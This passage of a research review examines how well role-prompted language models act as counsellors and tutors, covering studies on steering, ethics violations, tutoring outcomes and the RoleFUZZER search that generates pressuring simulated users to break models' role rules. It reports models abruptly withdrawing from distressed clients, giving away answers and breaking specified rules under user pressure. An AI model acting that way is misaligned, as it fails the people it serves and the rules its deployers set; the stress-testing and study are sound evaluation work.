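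The datasets also differ in language, model and prompt. All the Japanese conversations were between people. In the motivational interviewing set, the prompt discouraged GPT-4 from giving advice, while one of the peer support sets came from ordinary chats with commercial chatbots. The analysis adjusts for the kind of support but not for these differences, so a low rate of directing may partly reflect instructions discouraging it.

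The kind of support also explained about seven times as much of the variation in role states as whether the participants were human or AI did. The AI supporters probably used a narrower and more repetitive mix of these states, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

### A new instruction at every turn

Ting and colleagues next tried to bring a model's mix of role states closer to the human one. They compared three ways of directing DeepSeek-V3:

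- a baseline prompt that named the role and its general approach
- the same prompt with added guidance, such as reflecting what the person has said before offering any direction
- "Markov steering", which added a fresh instruction before every turn

Even the baseline prompt contained more than "You are a counsellor". It included instructions to listen empathically, ask open questions, use reflection and keep replies within 25 words.

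In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current one. The researchers calculated from human conversations how often each role state followed any given state, separately for the early, middle and late parts of a conversation. After an exploring turn, for example, human counsellors explored again 55% of the time and reflected 30% of the time. The steering program labelled the state of the model's last turn, picked the next state at random using these probabilities, and prompted the model to write a turn in that state.

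DeepSeek-V3 played both supporter and client in 270 conversations, each with 20 supporter turns. To compare its mix of states with the human mix, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

P and Q are the shares of each state in the two mixes, and M is the average of P and Q. The result is zero when the mixes are identical and grows as they become more different.

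| Prompting method | Motivational interviewing | Peer support | Counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.130 | 0.324 | 0.119 |
| Added guidance | 0.096 | 0.358 | 0.211 |
| Markov steering | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.036 |
| Reduction from baseline to steering | 85% | 84% | 70% |

Steering clearly brought the mix closest to the human one. It is less clear whether the added guidance helped. This table matches the labels to the prompts in the paper's appendix, and on that reading guidance made the mix less like the human one in both peer support and counselling. The main text reports an improvement in both, apparently because it uses the labels differently.

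#### Instructions that stop working

The model did not always produce the state it was told to produce. The table shows how often it did, as a share of the turns with that instruction.

| Instructed state | First 7 turns | Next 7 turns | Last 6 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 96.7% | 87.6% | 71.5% |
| Directing | 88.5% | 46.2% | 25.0% |
| Reflecting | 82.3% | 46.8% | 32.9% |
| Affirming | 51.7% | 62.6% | 73.2% |
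| Reframing | 7.7% | 25.0% | 28.9% |

Directing fell from 88.5% to 25.0% even though the program repeated the instruction each time it selected that state, so the model can't just have forgotten a prompt given at the start. As the conversation grew longer, the model became more likely to affirm and less likely to direct. This could matter if the woman who has hardly slept and sees little point in anything mentions it late in a conversation, because she may need the model to tell her clearly where to get help. But the experiment didn't test emergencies, and a specific instruction about crises might work better than a general one to give direction.

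#### A human mix is not the same as good support

A more basic weakness of steering as a way to improve support is that the program chooses the next state based only on the model's last state and the stage of the conversation, not on what the client has just said. It could choose affirmation just as the woman says that she doesn't want to live. The proportions across many conversations would look human even if individual replies were badly timed.

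The measurement was also somewhat circular, because DeepSeek-V3 both wrote and labelled the conversations. Ting and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that steered conversations help people more, and suggest that later versions should respond to the client's distress.

Comparing wording could be misleading. On an automatic measure of empathy, DeepSeek-V3 with the baseline prompt scored higher than the human supporters in motivational interviewing (0.870 to 0.823) and peer support (0.877 to 0.752). Yet in both settings its mix of role states was much further from the humans' mix than when the model was steered.

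### What practitioners noticed

Counting the counselling techniques a model uses can't show whether they were right for the client. For the 2025 study *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues asked people who could judge this.

For 18 months the researchers followed seven peer counsellors from an online platform that trains lay people in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The peers wrote prompts that told various GPT, Llama and Claude models to conduct a CBT session, then tested the prompts in 110 sessions about problems from their own lives. They met weekly to discuss what had gone wrong. When a model failed to ask about the user's values, for instance, they added an instruction to ask. After many rounds of correction, the final prompt was far more detailed than a role prompt.

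Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model replied to clients' messages from public transcripts. The researchers derived 15 ethical risks, in five groups, from all these comments and compared the risks with professional codes such as that of the American Psychological Association.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Poor adaptation to context | Applying a method rigidly; dismissing the client's lived experience |
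| Poor collaboration | Crowding out the client with long replies; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly suggesting that clients cause their own troubles |
| Deceptive empathy | Claiming to understand; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Poor safety and crisis management | Leaving users to spot bad advice; handling crises badly; failing to recognise its limits; abandoning the client |

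One case shows why the earlier counts can mislead, because the model used a recognised counselling technique where it did not fit. A client said she felt that she was a burden and that her father wished she had never been born. The model repeated this back and called it a heavy burden for her to bear. This technique, reflection, is common in good motivational interviewing, but the psychologists thought the reply strengthened a harmful belief that a CBT therapist would have helped her question.

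In another session, a client wrote about feeling lonely and called it "too depressing". The model apologised, said it could not provide the help they needed and suggested talking to a professional or someone they trusted. It gave no crisis number. One psychologist pointed out that the client had been talking about rejection and the model had responded with more rejection. The psychologists agreed that the model should not work beyond its competence, but objected to how abruptly it withdrew. The model's wording resembles a general safety refusal, so it may have come from post-training rather than the counselling prompt.

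Some items on the list are not failures of technique. Some of the practitioners considered "I understand" deceptive from a model, however well it suited the conversation, because there is no self that understands. The evidence of gender bias is hard to interpret. A peer found that messages about female perpetrators triggered warnings while those about male perpetrators did not, but the platform's moderation, rather than the model, could have caused this.

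The study was designed to find violations, and it shows that detailed prompts did not reliably prevent them in models of that period. It did not measure how often they occurred, and it does not show whether human counsellors would have avoided them.

### The same clients with human peers

*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024; final version October 2026) compares model and human counselling. It uses the same 27 simulated sessions and the same psychologists, so the two papers are not independent evidence. This time, the psychologists also read the original sessions, in which human peers had counselled the same clients.

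The human peers had 25 to 40 hours of training, based on the CBT manual that also shaped the model's prompt. The peers and the model were both supposed to identify a troubling event, ask about the client's thoughts, feelings and behaviour, and then help the client reconsider those thoughts. The psychologists were not told which sessions involved a model.

The model, GPT-4, kept closer to the method than the human peers did. It set a clear agenda, explained CBT concepts and suggested breathing exercises to a client with panic attacks. The peers sometimes wandered off the subject, and one paused to feed a neighbour's dog. They also sometimes tried to deal with too many thoughts at once or talked about themselves more than was useful.

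But the peer counsellors were better at finding out what mattered. One client with panic attacks had mentioned having a child. The peer counsellor asked whether the child had arrived recently and what the client's culture expected of a father, then used the answers to choose which thoughts to work on. The model had much the same information about the panic attacks, the child and the client's values, but did not explore how they were connected.

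The peers also encouraged clients to name their own errors in thinking, whereas the model tended to name the error for them, explain it at length and supply a better thought. One psychologist compared this to painting by numbers, the way trainees follow a method before they learn to adapt it to the person.

Small signs of listening also mattered. When a client said that training would take three years longer than expected, the peer wrote "Oh wow... 3 years??" and the client said more. Such remarks would impress few people as single replies, but the researchers argue that empathy builds up across a session. This could help explain why studies of isolated replies often favour AI. Ting and colleagues later found that words of assent almost disappeared from their simulated motivational interviews under all three ways of prompting, which fits this account.

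Neither the model nor the human peers handled danger well. The model ended conversations abruptly when clients mentioned subjects such as depression or self-harm. The human peers continued with cases beyond their training, and one treated self-harm as a common response to stress. Both missed signs of depression and drug use that the client had not stated directly. Overall, Iftikhar and colleagues judged the human peers moderately effective but uneven, and the model less effective.

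#### The cost of fixed client messages

That judgement depends on an unusual design. To avoid exposing vulnerable people to an untested system, the researchers kept the clients' original messages and generated only the counsellor's side. If the model did not ask a question that had drawn out more detail in the original session, they left that detail out. This was reasonable, but clients could not respond to anything new the model asked, so a promising question might be followed by a reply written to the original counsellor.

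The design makes collaboration especially hard to judge, because a client with fixed lines can't interrupt a lecture or turn down a suggestion. Iftikhar and colleagues recognise the problem and chose not to report the scores the psychologists gave on a standard scale of CBT skill. They based their conclusions on written comments and interviews instead. The blinding may also have been incomplete. Some of the psychologists' comments quoted in the ethics paper refer to "the chatbot", though they may have made these after learning which sessions were which.

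Still, the complaint about imposed solutions matches the excess of problem-solving in BOLT. The two projects used different prompts, clients and ways of judging, so a shared quirk of method is less likely to explain the match. Both relied heavily on GPT-4, however, so the match is weaker evidence about newer models.

### Do clients get better?

None of these studies measured whether a client felt or functioned better afterwards. We also can't infer good outcomes from the techniques alone, because researchers disagree about how much techniques matter even in human therapy. Iftikhar and colleagues cite some work that links cognitive and behavioural methods to improvement, and other work that finds the relationship between therapist and client more important than following a protocol. How closely a model's mix of techniques matches that of human counsellors may therefore not show whether it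 helps clients.

The best outcome evidence they describe is Heinz and colleagues' randomised controlled trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. People with depression or anxiety showed clinically significant improvements in mood and wellbeing. But clinicians reviewed every message the chatbot sent and contacted participants to correct inappropriate ones. The trial is therefore good evidence that a language model can be part of helpful treatment, but much weaker evidence about a general model with a four-word prompt and nobody checking its replies.

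The older chatbots Woebot and Wysa are even less like a model given a role prompt. Studies linked both to reduced symptoms of depression, but according to Iftikhar and colleagues they followed predefined scripts, as the original Tessa did.

A direct test would randomly assign volunteers with mild difficulties to a role-prompted general model, a purpose-built system or a trained human peer, and compare their symptoms some weeks later. Clinicians would need to monitor all three groups for danger. If they also corrected the general model's replies, the trial would no longer measure the effect of the prompt alone. They could instead step in only when someone was at risk and count each such case as a failure of the system.

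## Does a model told to tutor help students learn?

Tutoring is easier to judge than counselling because a student can later sit an exam without the tutor. But tutoring conflicts more directly with a model's training as an assistant, since a tutor must sometimes withhold help a student asks for.

Suppose a student has to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, and types "What is the answer?" A helpful assistant would reply 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. A tutor might instead ask what the student knows about the slopes of parallel lines. Too little help can leave the student stuck, but too much lets them skip the work they would have learned from. Education researchers call this the assistance dilemma.

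In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a review of research on language models as tutors, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) argue that solving problems and teaching are different goals, and that a model trained to be correct will usually give the whole answer. They cite Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' experiment with simulated students, in which a tutor model gave away more solutions when it was rewarded more for getting problems solved immediately. Under stricter teaching rules, the simulated students completed fewer problems in the short term.

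### What a general assistant gives students

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how much help students get from a general model with no teaching instructions. The 203 students, on an introductory AI course at a US university, could chat with GPT-4o mini while they worked on seven programming assignments. The system prompt was just "You are a helpful assistant," so the results show the default behaviour that a tutor prompt would have to change, not the effect of such a prompt.

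The researchers sorted 14,637 replies by how much of the task they left to the student.

| Level of help | What the reply does | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | Gives a complete solution that the student can use directly | 55.2% |
| Explaining | Explains an approach that the student must still apply | 40.3% |
| Hinting | Points to a relevant concept, function or error, without a concrete solution | 0.3% |
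| Prompting | Asks the student to reason or try something | 2.0% |
| Minimal | Gives no real help with the task | 2.2% |

Only 43 of the replies were hints. The share of complete solutions is probably an underestimate. GPT-4o mini also did the labelling. In a sample of 300 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, it classed 57 solutions as explanations but only nine explanations as solutions. The researchers also left out the last reply of each conversation because they wanted to see what students did next. This may have excluded many complete solutions, since a conversation may well end once the student has one.

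Some of this help was appropriate. An explanation is a reasonable answer to a question about a concept, and some students asked the model outright to write code. Requests for code received the most direct help, averaging 3.72 on a scale from 0 (minimal) to 4 (solving), but the average for questions about concepts was also high, at 3.38.

Students most often asked the model to write something else after it gave a complete solution (29.7% of the time), and most often asked about a concept after it gave an explanation (40.5%). The kind of help may have caused this difference, or students who wanted finished code may have kept asking for it.

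The course also had three exams that students took without the model. Lee and colleagues predicted the scores from students' earlier results and the kinds of messages they had sent. Adding the average level of help explained only one or two more percentage points of the variation in scores, and none of the improvements was significant. The level of help may still matter. Almost every student received explanations and solutions, so the data contained too few hints to show whether hints would have taught them more.

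### Does the help fit the student?

Before language models, developers built intelligent tutoring systems, which use hand-written rules to guide students through problems. Many track which skills a student has mastered and adjust their help accordingly. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) tested whether language models adjust to students in a similar way.

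They used 75 short scenarios from sessions in which children solved equations in one of these systems, Lynnette, with a parent helping. The prompt gave the model a persona, some examples and details of the session, and asked for three messages that the parent could send. The researchers then made five shortened versions of each scenario. Each version left out one of the following:

- the steps the student had got right
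- the steps the student had got wrong
- the next step that Lynnette suggested
- the skills involved in the current step
- the hints the student had seen

With 75 scenarios, six versions of each and three models, this produced 1,350 responses, which the researchers call instructional moves.

The removals matter because a message can sound like good tutoring without depending on the student. Llama3-8B, the smallest model, suggested "Tell me what you think you should do next to solve for x." That would suit a child who had made a mistake, hadn't started or had nearly finished, so you can't tell from the message alone whether the model chose it for this child. But if the researchers delete the child's mistake from the prompt and the model still writes much the same message, the mistake probably had little influence. If the message changes, the model used the information, though not necessarily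 well.

Borchers and Shou measured how much the responses changed by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar responses lie close together. They calculated the average distance between responses to the full and shortened prompts, then compared it with the distances they got by shuffling the responses at random.

Responses changed significantly in only one of the 15 combinations of model and missing information, when Llama3-70B's prompt left out the student's wrong steps (p = 0.035). GPT-4o and Llama3-8B showed no significant change whatever the researchers removed. One significant result in 15 could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that leaving out the wrong steps affected Llama3-70B's responses.

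However, the test counted a removal as significant only if it changed a response at least as much as switching to another scenario typically would, because the shuffling mixed responses to different scenarios. In 11 of the 15 comparisons, the full and shortened prompts produced responses closer together than at least 90% of the shuffled sets. This suggests that the models were responding to something in the scenario, perhaps only the equation the child was working on. The removed details also overlapped. For example, a prompt without the hints still contained the suggested next step, so the model may have lost little information. The experiment is good evidence that no single detail strongly shaped the help, but it can't rule out smaller adjustments.

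The researchers also used a classifier trained to judge tutors' replies, which rated 68% of Llama3-8B's responses to errors as sound, compared with 55% for GPT-4o and 47% for Llama3-70B. The margins of error were 11 to 14 points, so the order is uncertain. Llama3-8B did well on this measure even though its advice was often generic and its text sometimes garbled. The classifier checked for praise and indirect correction, which a model can produce without tailoring its reply much to the student.

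Borchers and Shou conclude that tutoring by current language models is unlikely to match the learning benefits of established tutoring systems. They didn't measure learning, though, and they tested models from 2024.

### Ratings close to those of expert tutors

Models look better when people rate their replies to a particular mistake. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared seven models with expert and novice human tutors, using 2,444 replies to 296 conversations in which a school student had made a mathematical error. Human annotators had given each reply up to two points each for identifying the mistake, showing where it was, giving guidance and making clear what to do next.

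The experts' replies consistently scored above the average for the same conversation, and the novices' replies scored well below it. The larger models scored close to the experts on average, while Phi-3, one of the smallest, scored about as low as the novices.

The researchers then compared replies to the same mistake to find which features predicted a higher score. Replies tended to score higher the more they restated what students had said and pressed them to check their answers or explain their reasoning. Higher-scoring replies also used a wider vocabulary. More polite replies scored lower, as did those with more "agentic" language, meaning words that express intention, control and action.

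The models pressed students for accuracy and reasoning less than the experts did, and their replies were longer, more polite and harder to read. Their ratings came close to the experts' even though they made less use of some of the moves that predicted high ratings. A likely reason is that the annotators gave credit for finding the mistake and explaining what to do, which models often do well.

The scoring also didn't penalize tutors for doing the student's work. Suppose the student looking for a parallel line had used a slope of 2. A tutor could reply, "The slope should be 2/3, so write y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2) and simplify." This reply might earn all eight points because it identifies and locates the error, gives guidance and states the next step, but it leaves the student with only some algebra to do.

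In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) used a measure that does penalise giving away answers. They trained a small scoring model to score guiding questions and hints above replies that contained part of the solution. In a separate test, it scored an expert teacher's reply above a novice's 84% of the time. The researchers then used it to compare models' replies with those of human teachers.

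Each model received two prompts. One was close to an ordinary role prompt and asked the model to reply as "an experienced math teacher in a useful and caring way". The other listed desired behaviours, such as nudging students, asking guiding questions and not overwhelming them. The table shows how often the scoring model rated the language model's reply above the teacher's, so 50% means the two did equally well. LearnLM is a model that Google trained for teaching.

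| Model | Short role | List of behaviours | Short role, longer conversations | List of behaviours, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 82% | 46% | 70% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 64% | 68% | 66% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63% | 70% | 49% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 67% | 46% | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 63% | 45% | 40% |

GPT-4o improved greatly when the prompt spelled out how to teach, which suggests it could tutor this way but didn't when told only to be an experienced teacher. The other models gained much less or nothing, so a longer prompt isn't a reliable fix. In longer conversations, all the models in the table except LearnLM did worse with the short role.

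Being good at mathematics didn't make a model a good tutor. Qwen2.5-Math solved 88% of a set of word problems, but a scoring model rated its replies to students above the teachers' only 6% of the time. The small Llama-3.2-3B solved 60%, and with the short role its replies beat the teachers' 64% of the time. Llama may have been the better tutor, but the scoring model may also have rated simple questions too highly, as the classifier in the Lynnette study may have. Neither study tested whether students learned from the replies.

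### Practice scores and exam scores

The best evidence on learning comes from a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; journal version 2025). Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned whole classes to practise mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4 or with only their books and notes.

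Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher first reviewed a topic, then the students worked on practice problems with whatever help their group had. They then took an exam without a computer or notes. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised. Their practice and exam scores both counted towards their grades.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper, includes the prompt for one version, GPT Base. The researchers gave the model the goal of tutoring a student and helping them through the process of solving the problem. The experiment is therefore close to a test of a short tutor prompt, although the researchers describe GPT Base as similar to the ordinary ChatGPT interface. They also instructed the model to follow the student's instructions carefully, which made it more likely to give students whatever they asked for.

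The prompt for the other version, GPT Tutor, was much longer. It told the model to ask for the student's work before helping, to give as little information as possible at first, and never to give the full solution. It also contained material teachers had written for each problem, including the correct solution, common mistakes and ways to respond to them.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
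| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

(The scores for the GPT groups come from adding the estimated effects to the average of the group with only books and notes.)

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had almost no effect on exam scores. The longer prompt largely prevented the harm, but students who used GPT Tutor learned no more than those who had only books and notes.

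#### Why practice didn't carry over

Wrong methods learned from GPT Base do not seem to explain the lower exam scores. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, and its mistakes lowered students' practice scores. But they found no evidence that faulty reasoning on a practice problem lowered scores on the matching exam problem.

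They think it more likely that students used the model as a crutch. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and its arithmetic errors hurt practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors, even though students should have found the arithmetic easier to check, so many of them were probably copying. With GPT Tutor, students sent more messages, and over the four sessions they learned to ask for help and try the problems themselves.

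Today's models would make far fewer mistakes on these problems than GPT-4 did, but if the crutch explanation is right, greater accuracy wouldn't necessarily help students learn, because they can copy correct answers too. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which pools earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, including ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. This is only weak support, because a real difference may be hard to detect across such varied studies.

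#### How much credit the prompt deserves

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in its rules about hints, its correct solutions and its notes on common mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show that the role alone caused the improvement. The researchers estimated that, on problems GPT Base always got right, GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 points and GPT Tutor raised them by 34. Much of GPT Tutor's advantage in practice scores therefore seems to have come from having the correct solution.

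The solutions are a less likely reason for the better exam scores, because GPT Base's reasoning errors didn't seem to carry over to the exam. The rules about hints may have mattered more, but the teachers' notes also contained advice on how to teach each problem. For the parallel-line problem, the teachers advised starting with a question about the slopes of parallel lines if the student had made no progress. A model given only the hint rules would have had to generate that question on its own. The experiment didn't test the rules and the notes separately.

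#### More encouraging results

Other studies have found that help from models can improve learning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to receive no hints, hints written by human tutors or hints written by ChatGPT as they worked on algebra or statistics. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, although its gains didn't differ significantly from those of the human-hint group. But ChatGPT wrote hints for a practice system, a narrower job than talking with someone who wants the answer.

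*GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025) also reports benefits, for high school students learning English. The researchers developed a prompting strategy that had GPT-4 run interactive homework sessions, so they too gave the model more than the name of a role.

Adak and colleagues conclude from studies with real students that language models can improve learning, but the benefit depends on how the teaching is structured, how much students engage and how researchers measure learning. Of about 88 studies they examined, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured a later result for the learner or the task. Just nine combined an estimate of what the student knew, help based on that estimate, an explicit teaching approach and a measured result.

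### What students prefer

Students' own opinions are a poor guide to how much they have learned. In the Turkish experiment, students with GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, though they had not.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Students' Preferences for AI Roles in Mathematical Modelling*, asked 26 university students who had taken no university mathematics to compare five AI roles. Each student spent four minutes on a problem with each role, in random order, then ranked the roles from 1 (best) to 5.

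| Role | What the prompt told the model to do | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Explain systematically and give step-by-step solutions | 2.35 |
| Excellent student | Give correct answers quickly, with little explanation | 2.46 |
| Peer | Work together as an equal who may make mistakes | 2.85 |
| Teaching assistant | Ask questions and give hints, but never direct answers | 2.92 |
| Struggling student | Show confusion and make frequent errors | 4.42 |

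The two roles that readily gave answers ranked highest, and the teaching assistant, which withheld them, ranked fourth. This fits the idea that students prefer direct help, but the differences among the top four were not significant. The order in which participants used the roles may also have lowered the teaching assistant's ranking. In four of the five sequences, it immediately followed the tutor, so most participants were refused answers just after receiving full solutions. With only four minutes for each problem, hints may have seemed especially frustrating.

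The trial measured preference, confidence and ease of use, not learning. Its tutor gave step-by-step solutions, whereas the prompt for GPT Tutor prohibited them. A model told only "You are a maths tutor" could reasonably give solutions or withhold them.

### Instructions for each turn

Adak and colleagues describe a shift from general prompts such as "be Socratic", which tells a model to teach through questions, to explicit decisions about what to do next. Some systems choose a teaching move before the model writes its reply, and others keep a plan that they update as the student progresses. Researchers can then check whether a system chose the right kind of help separately from how well it expressed that help.

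*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutoring system for two university programming courses. The system sorts help into eight levels. The lowest is encouragement with no new content, the fourth is a leading question about the next step, the fifth is a description of the approach in words, and the highest is a complete working program.

Before each reply, an ordinary computer program sets the highest level of help the model may give, based mainly on a record of what the student has mastered. The limit is lower for students who have mastered more, so that they work more out for themselves. If a student shows faulty code and asks for help, the program allows at least a description in words. It doesn't read the student's messages, so students can't raise the limit by arguing for more help.

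The model then receives the limit as an instruction and writes its reply. Another program removes code that would give away the solution, and a second language model checks risky replies and can have them rewritten. Pisan also treats refusing too much as a failure, because frustrated students may go back to an ordinary chatbot.

The main model's prompt is about 160,000 characters long and includes a persona based on the instructor's lectures. Pisan still calls prompt instructions "necessary but not sufficient". He thinks a single prompt is overloaded when it has to make a model warm, Socratic, accurate and unwilling to reveal answers, because these aims interfere with one another.

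This approach reflects the limits of short prompts. "You are a tutor" doesn't specify how much a particular student knows or how much help to give at a given point in a problem. Even with a longer prompt, the model has to judge this. Pisan takes much of that judgement away from the model and also checks whether it has followed its instructions. The checks are a sensible precaution, since DeepSeek-V3 often failed to follow the new instructions it was given at each turn in the counselling experiments by Ting and colleagues.

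The design met its own targets in tests with scripted students, some of whom pressed for the answer, but Pisan doesn't claim it improves learning. More structure doesn't guarantee that students learn more. Adak and colleagues cite a tutoring system by Schmucker and colleagues in which two model-driven characters follow a script teachers can edit. Students found it more engaging than reading, but it gave them no significant advantage in short-term learning.

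## Does the role hold under demanding users, long conversations and a goal to maximise?

A model may tutor a patient student well but give the whole answer to one whose homework is due in an hour. Short conversations with cooperative users won't reveal this failure, so researchers have begun testing whether models keep to their roles under pressure.

### A search for users who break the role

In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep to a role when a believable user wants something the role forbids. They wrote a specification with four rules for each of five roles: a tutor, a financial adviser, a job interviewer, a villain in a fantasy game, and a web agent that does office work in a company's customer database. The tutor, for example, must guide students through a problem but never give them the final answer.

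The method comes from fuzzing, which finds bugs in software by feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs. Some fuzzers keep a map of the kinds of input they have tried and favour kinds they haven't. Here the inputs are simulated users, and the map is a grid of 64 cells. Each cell combines one of four things a user may want (such as information or a piece of writing), one of four ways of pursuing it (such as being sociable), and one of the role's four rules. The categories of user behaviour come from a study of 1,200 real conversations between people and AI.

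The researchers used one model, GPT-5-mini, for every part of the search:

1. As planner, it invented a user whose legitimate need conflicted with one of the rules.
2. As the user, it wrote that person's messages without seeing how the tested model was scoring.
3. As monitor, it checked that each message sounded like that person, and asked for another version if it did not.
4. As judge, it scored every reply against all four rules.

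The planner then used the scores to design more users. In the first round, 40% of conversations covered cells the search had rarely sampled, and 45% were variations on scenarios that had already led to violations. By the last round, variations made up 60%.

Each of the 15 campaigns tested one model in one role, with 240 eight-turn conversations. The models were Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B-it, which have public weights, and Claude Haiku 4.5. Every campaign covered at least 89% of the grid. When the researchers asked a model to invent difficult users without the grid, the same number of conversations covered only 39% to 69% of it and found fewer kinds of failure.

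Human annotators found 87% of the simulated users' messages acceptably natural. They agreed with the judge about as often (76%) as with each other (77%).

### Where the roles failed

The table shows how often each model clearly broke some of the rules, as a share of conversations.

| Role | Rule | Qwen3-32B | Gemma4-31B-it | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Never give the complete solution | 83.6% | 27.8% | 40.8% |
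| Tutor | Adapt to the student's needs and pace | 4.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Financial adviser | Understand the client before advising | 37.3% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Job interviewer | Keep to the interview structure and don't supply answers | 81.1% | 11.1% | 19.0% |
| Web agent | Put company policy above the user's wishes | 32.9% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Game villain | Ease off when the player signals real discomfort | 58.0% | 62.4% | 3.8% |
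| Game villain | Stay in character | 4.0% | 19.7% | 73.0% |

Failures were most common where the role required the model to withhold help that the user wanted. In one conversation, a student asked the tutor for help minutes before a quiz deadline. The model offered to "walk through two specific examples from your quiz" and then solved both in full, which sounded like tutoring but left the student nothing to do. In another, the financial adviser told a client where to put $500,000 without finding out enough about the client's goals or risk tolerance.

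Ghate and colleagues think a model trained to be helpful will side with the user when the user's goal conflicts with the specification. The two tutor rules in the table fit this explanation, because the models rarely broke the one that told them to accommodate the student.

The tutor was better at keeping other students' information private, and clear breaches of that rule ranged from 0% to 3.1%. The model may have had few real secrets to reveal, and post-training may already discourage it from disclosing personal information. Ghate and colleagues suggest that how well a rule holds depends largely on which trained habit it opposes.

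#### Opposite failures from one specification

The villain, Lord Malachar the Undying, had to be menacing and never break character, but he also had to ease off at once if the player used the safeword "lantern", asked to stop or showed real distress. Qwen and Gemma often kept going after these signals. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely did, but it dropped the character in 73.0% of conversations, especially when players tried to stop the scene or stepped outside the story.

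These rules are hard to follow together. A model that openly pauses the game for a distressed player may break the rule against admitting that it is a game, although the specification does allow a pause that stays lightly in character. Haiku's mistake is the safer one for a real player. An average score across the four rules would hide that difference, so anyone choosing a model for such a game would need a separate score for each rule.

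### From kinds of failure to everyday rates

The percentages in the table don't estimate how often a deployed tutor would give answers away. The planner had to create a conflict with a rule, and the simulated users had instructions not to be satisfied until they got what they needed. Each scenario that broke a rule could also lead to more like it. The everyday rate depends on how common each situation is:

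everyday rate = Σ P(breach | situation) × P(situation)

Suppose that 2% of conversations with a tutor involve a student facing an imminent deadline, and the model gives in during 80% of them. These conversations would add 1.6 percentage points to the everyday rate. A guided search can roughly estimate the 80%, but the 2% has to come from records of real use. That share could be large for a tutor, since "What is the answer?" was the most common message to the basic GPT-4 tutor in the Turkish school experiment.

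Comparisons between models also need some care. Each campaign followed the failures of the model it was testing, so the three columns don't come from identical tests. That difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Qwen and Gemma as tutors.

The search is better at showing that a failure is repeatable. When a scenario made Qwen clearly break the tutor rule it targeted, 64% of the variations on that scenario did too. A developer could use such results to decide which rules to reinforce.

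#### What this means for one-line prompts

Ghate and colleagues found that models broke even rules written in their prompts, but they didn't test short prompts, so their results don't show whether a one-line prompt does worse. If a model told only "You are a tutor" gives a complete solution, it contradicts nothing in its prompt, so a test based on the prompt's wording would find no violation.

A short prompt leaves the model relying on its trained habits in the situations where they cause trouble. Detailed prompts improved GPT-4o's tutoring replies and largely prevented the harm in the Turkish experiment, so written rules may reduce failures even if they don't eliminate them.

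*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) contains a pair of prompts suited to a direct comparison. The first is just "You are the presiding Judge." The second adds six obligations, including staying impartial under social pressure and weighing evidence over rhetoric or persistence. Running prompts like these against the same simulated users would show how much the written obligations affect behaviour.

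### Long conversations

Most of the failures Ghate and colleagues found came too early to look like role drift, the gradual departure from a prescribed role. As a tutor, Qwen had clearly broken the rule under test in 22% of conversations by its first reply, 41% by its third and 48% by its seventh. New breaches became rarer with each turn. Some models therefore never adopted part of the role, though eight turns are too few to show how a role weakens over a long conversation.

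*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a proposed framework for judging whether an AI system keeps a stable identity, allows the system to change roles if it openly announces the change and states its scope and duration. Its example of a failure is an assistant that says it only gives medical information and doesn't diagnose or prescribe, but then tells a user that the symptoms sound like a urinary tract infection and names a drug treatment. The diagnosis may be correct, but the assistant hasn't told the user that it is now acting as a prescriber.

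#### How researchers measure drift

To measure drift, researchers have to repeat the same test at different points in a conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues do this by combining dialogues of more than 100 rounds with standard sets of test questions. They tested how well seven models kept their personas, followed instructions and behaved safely.

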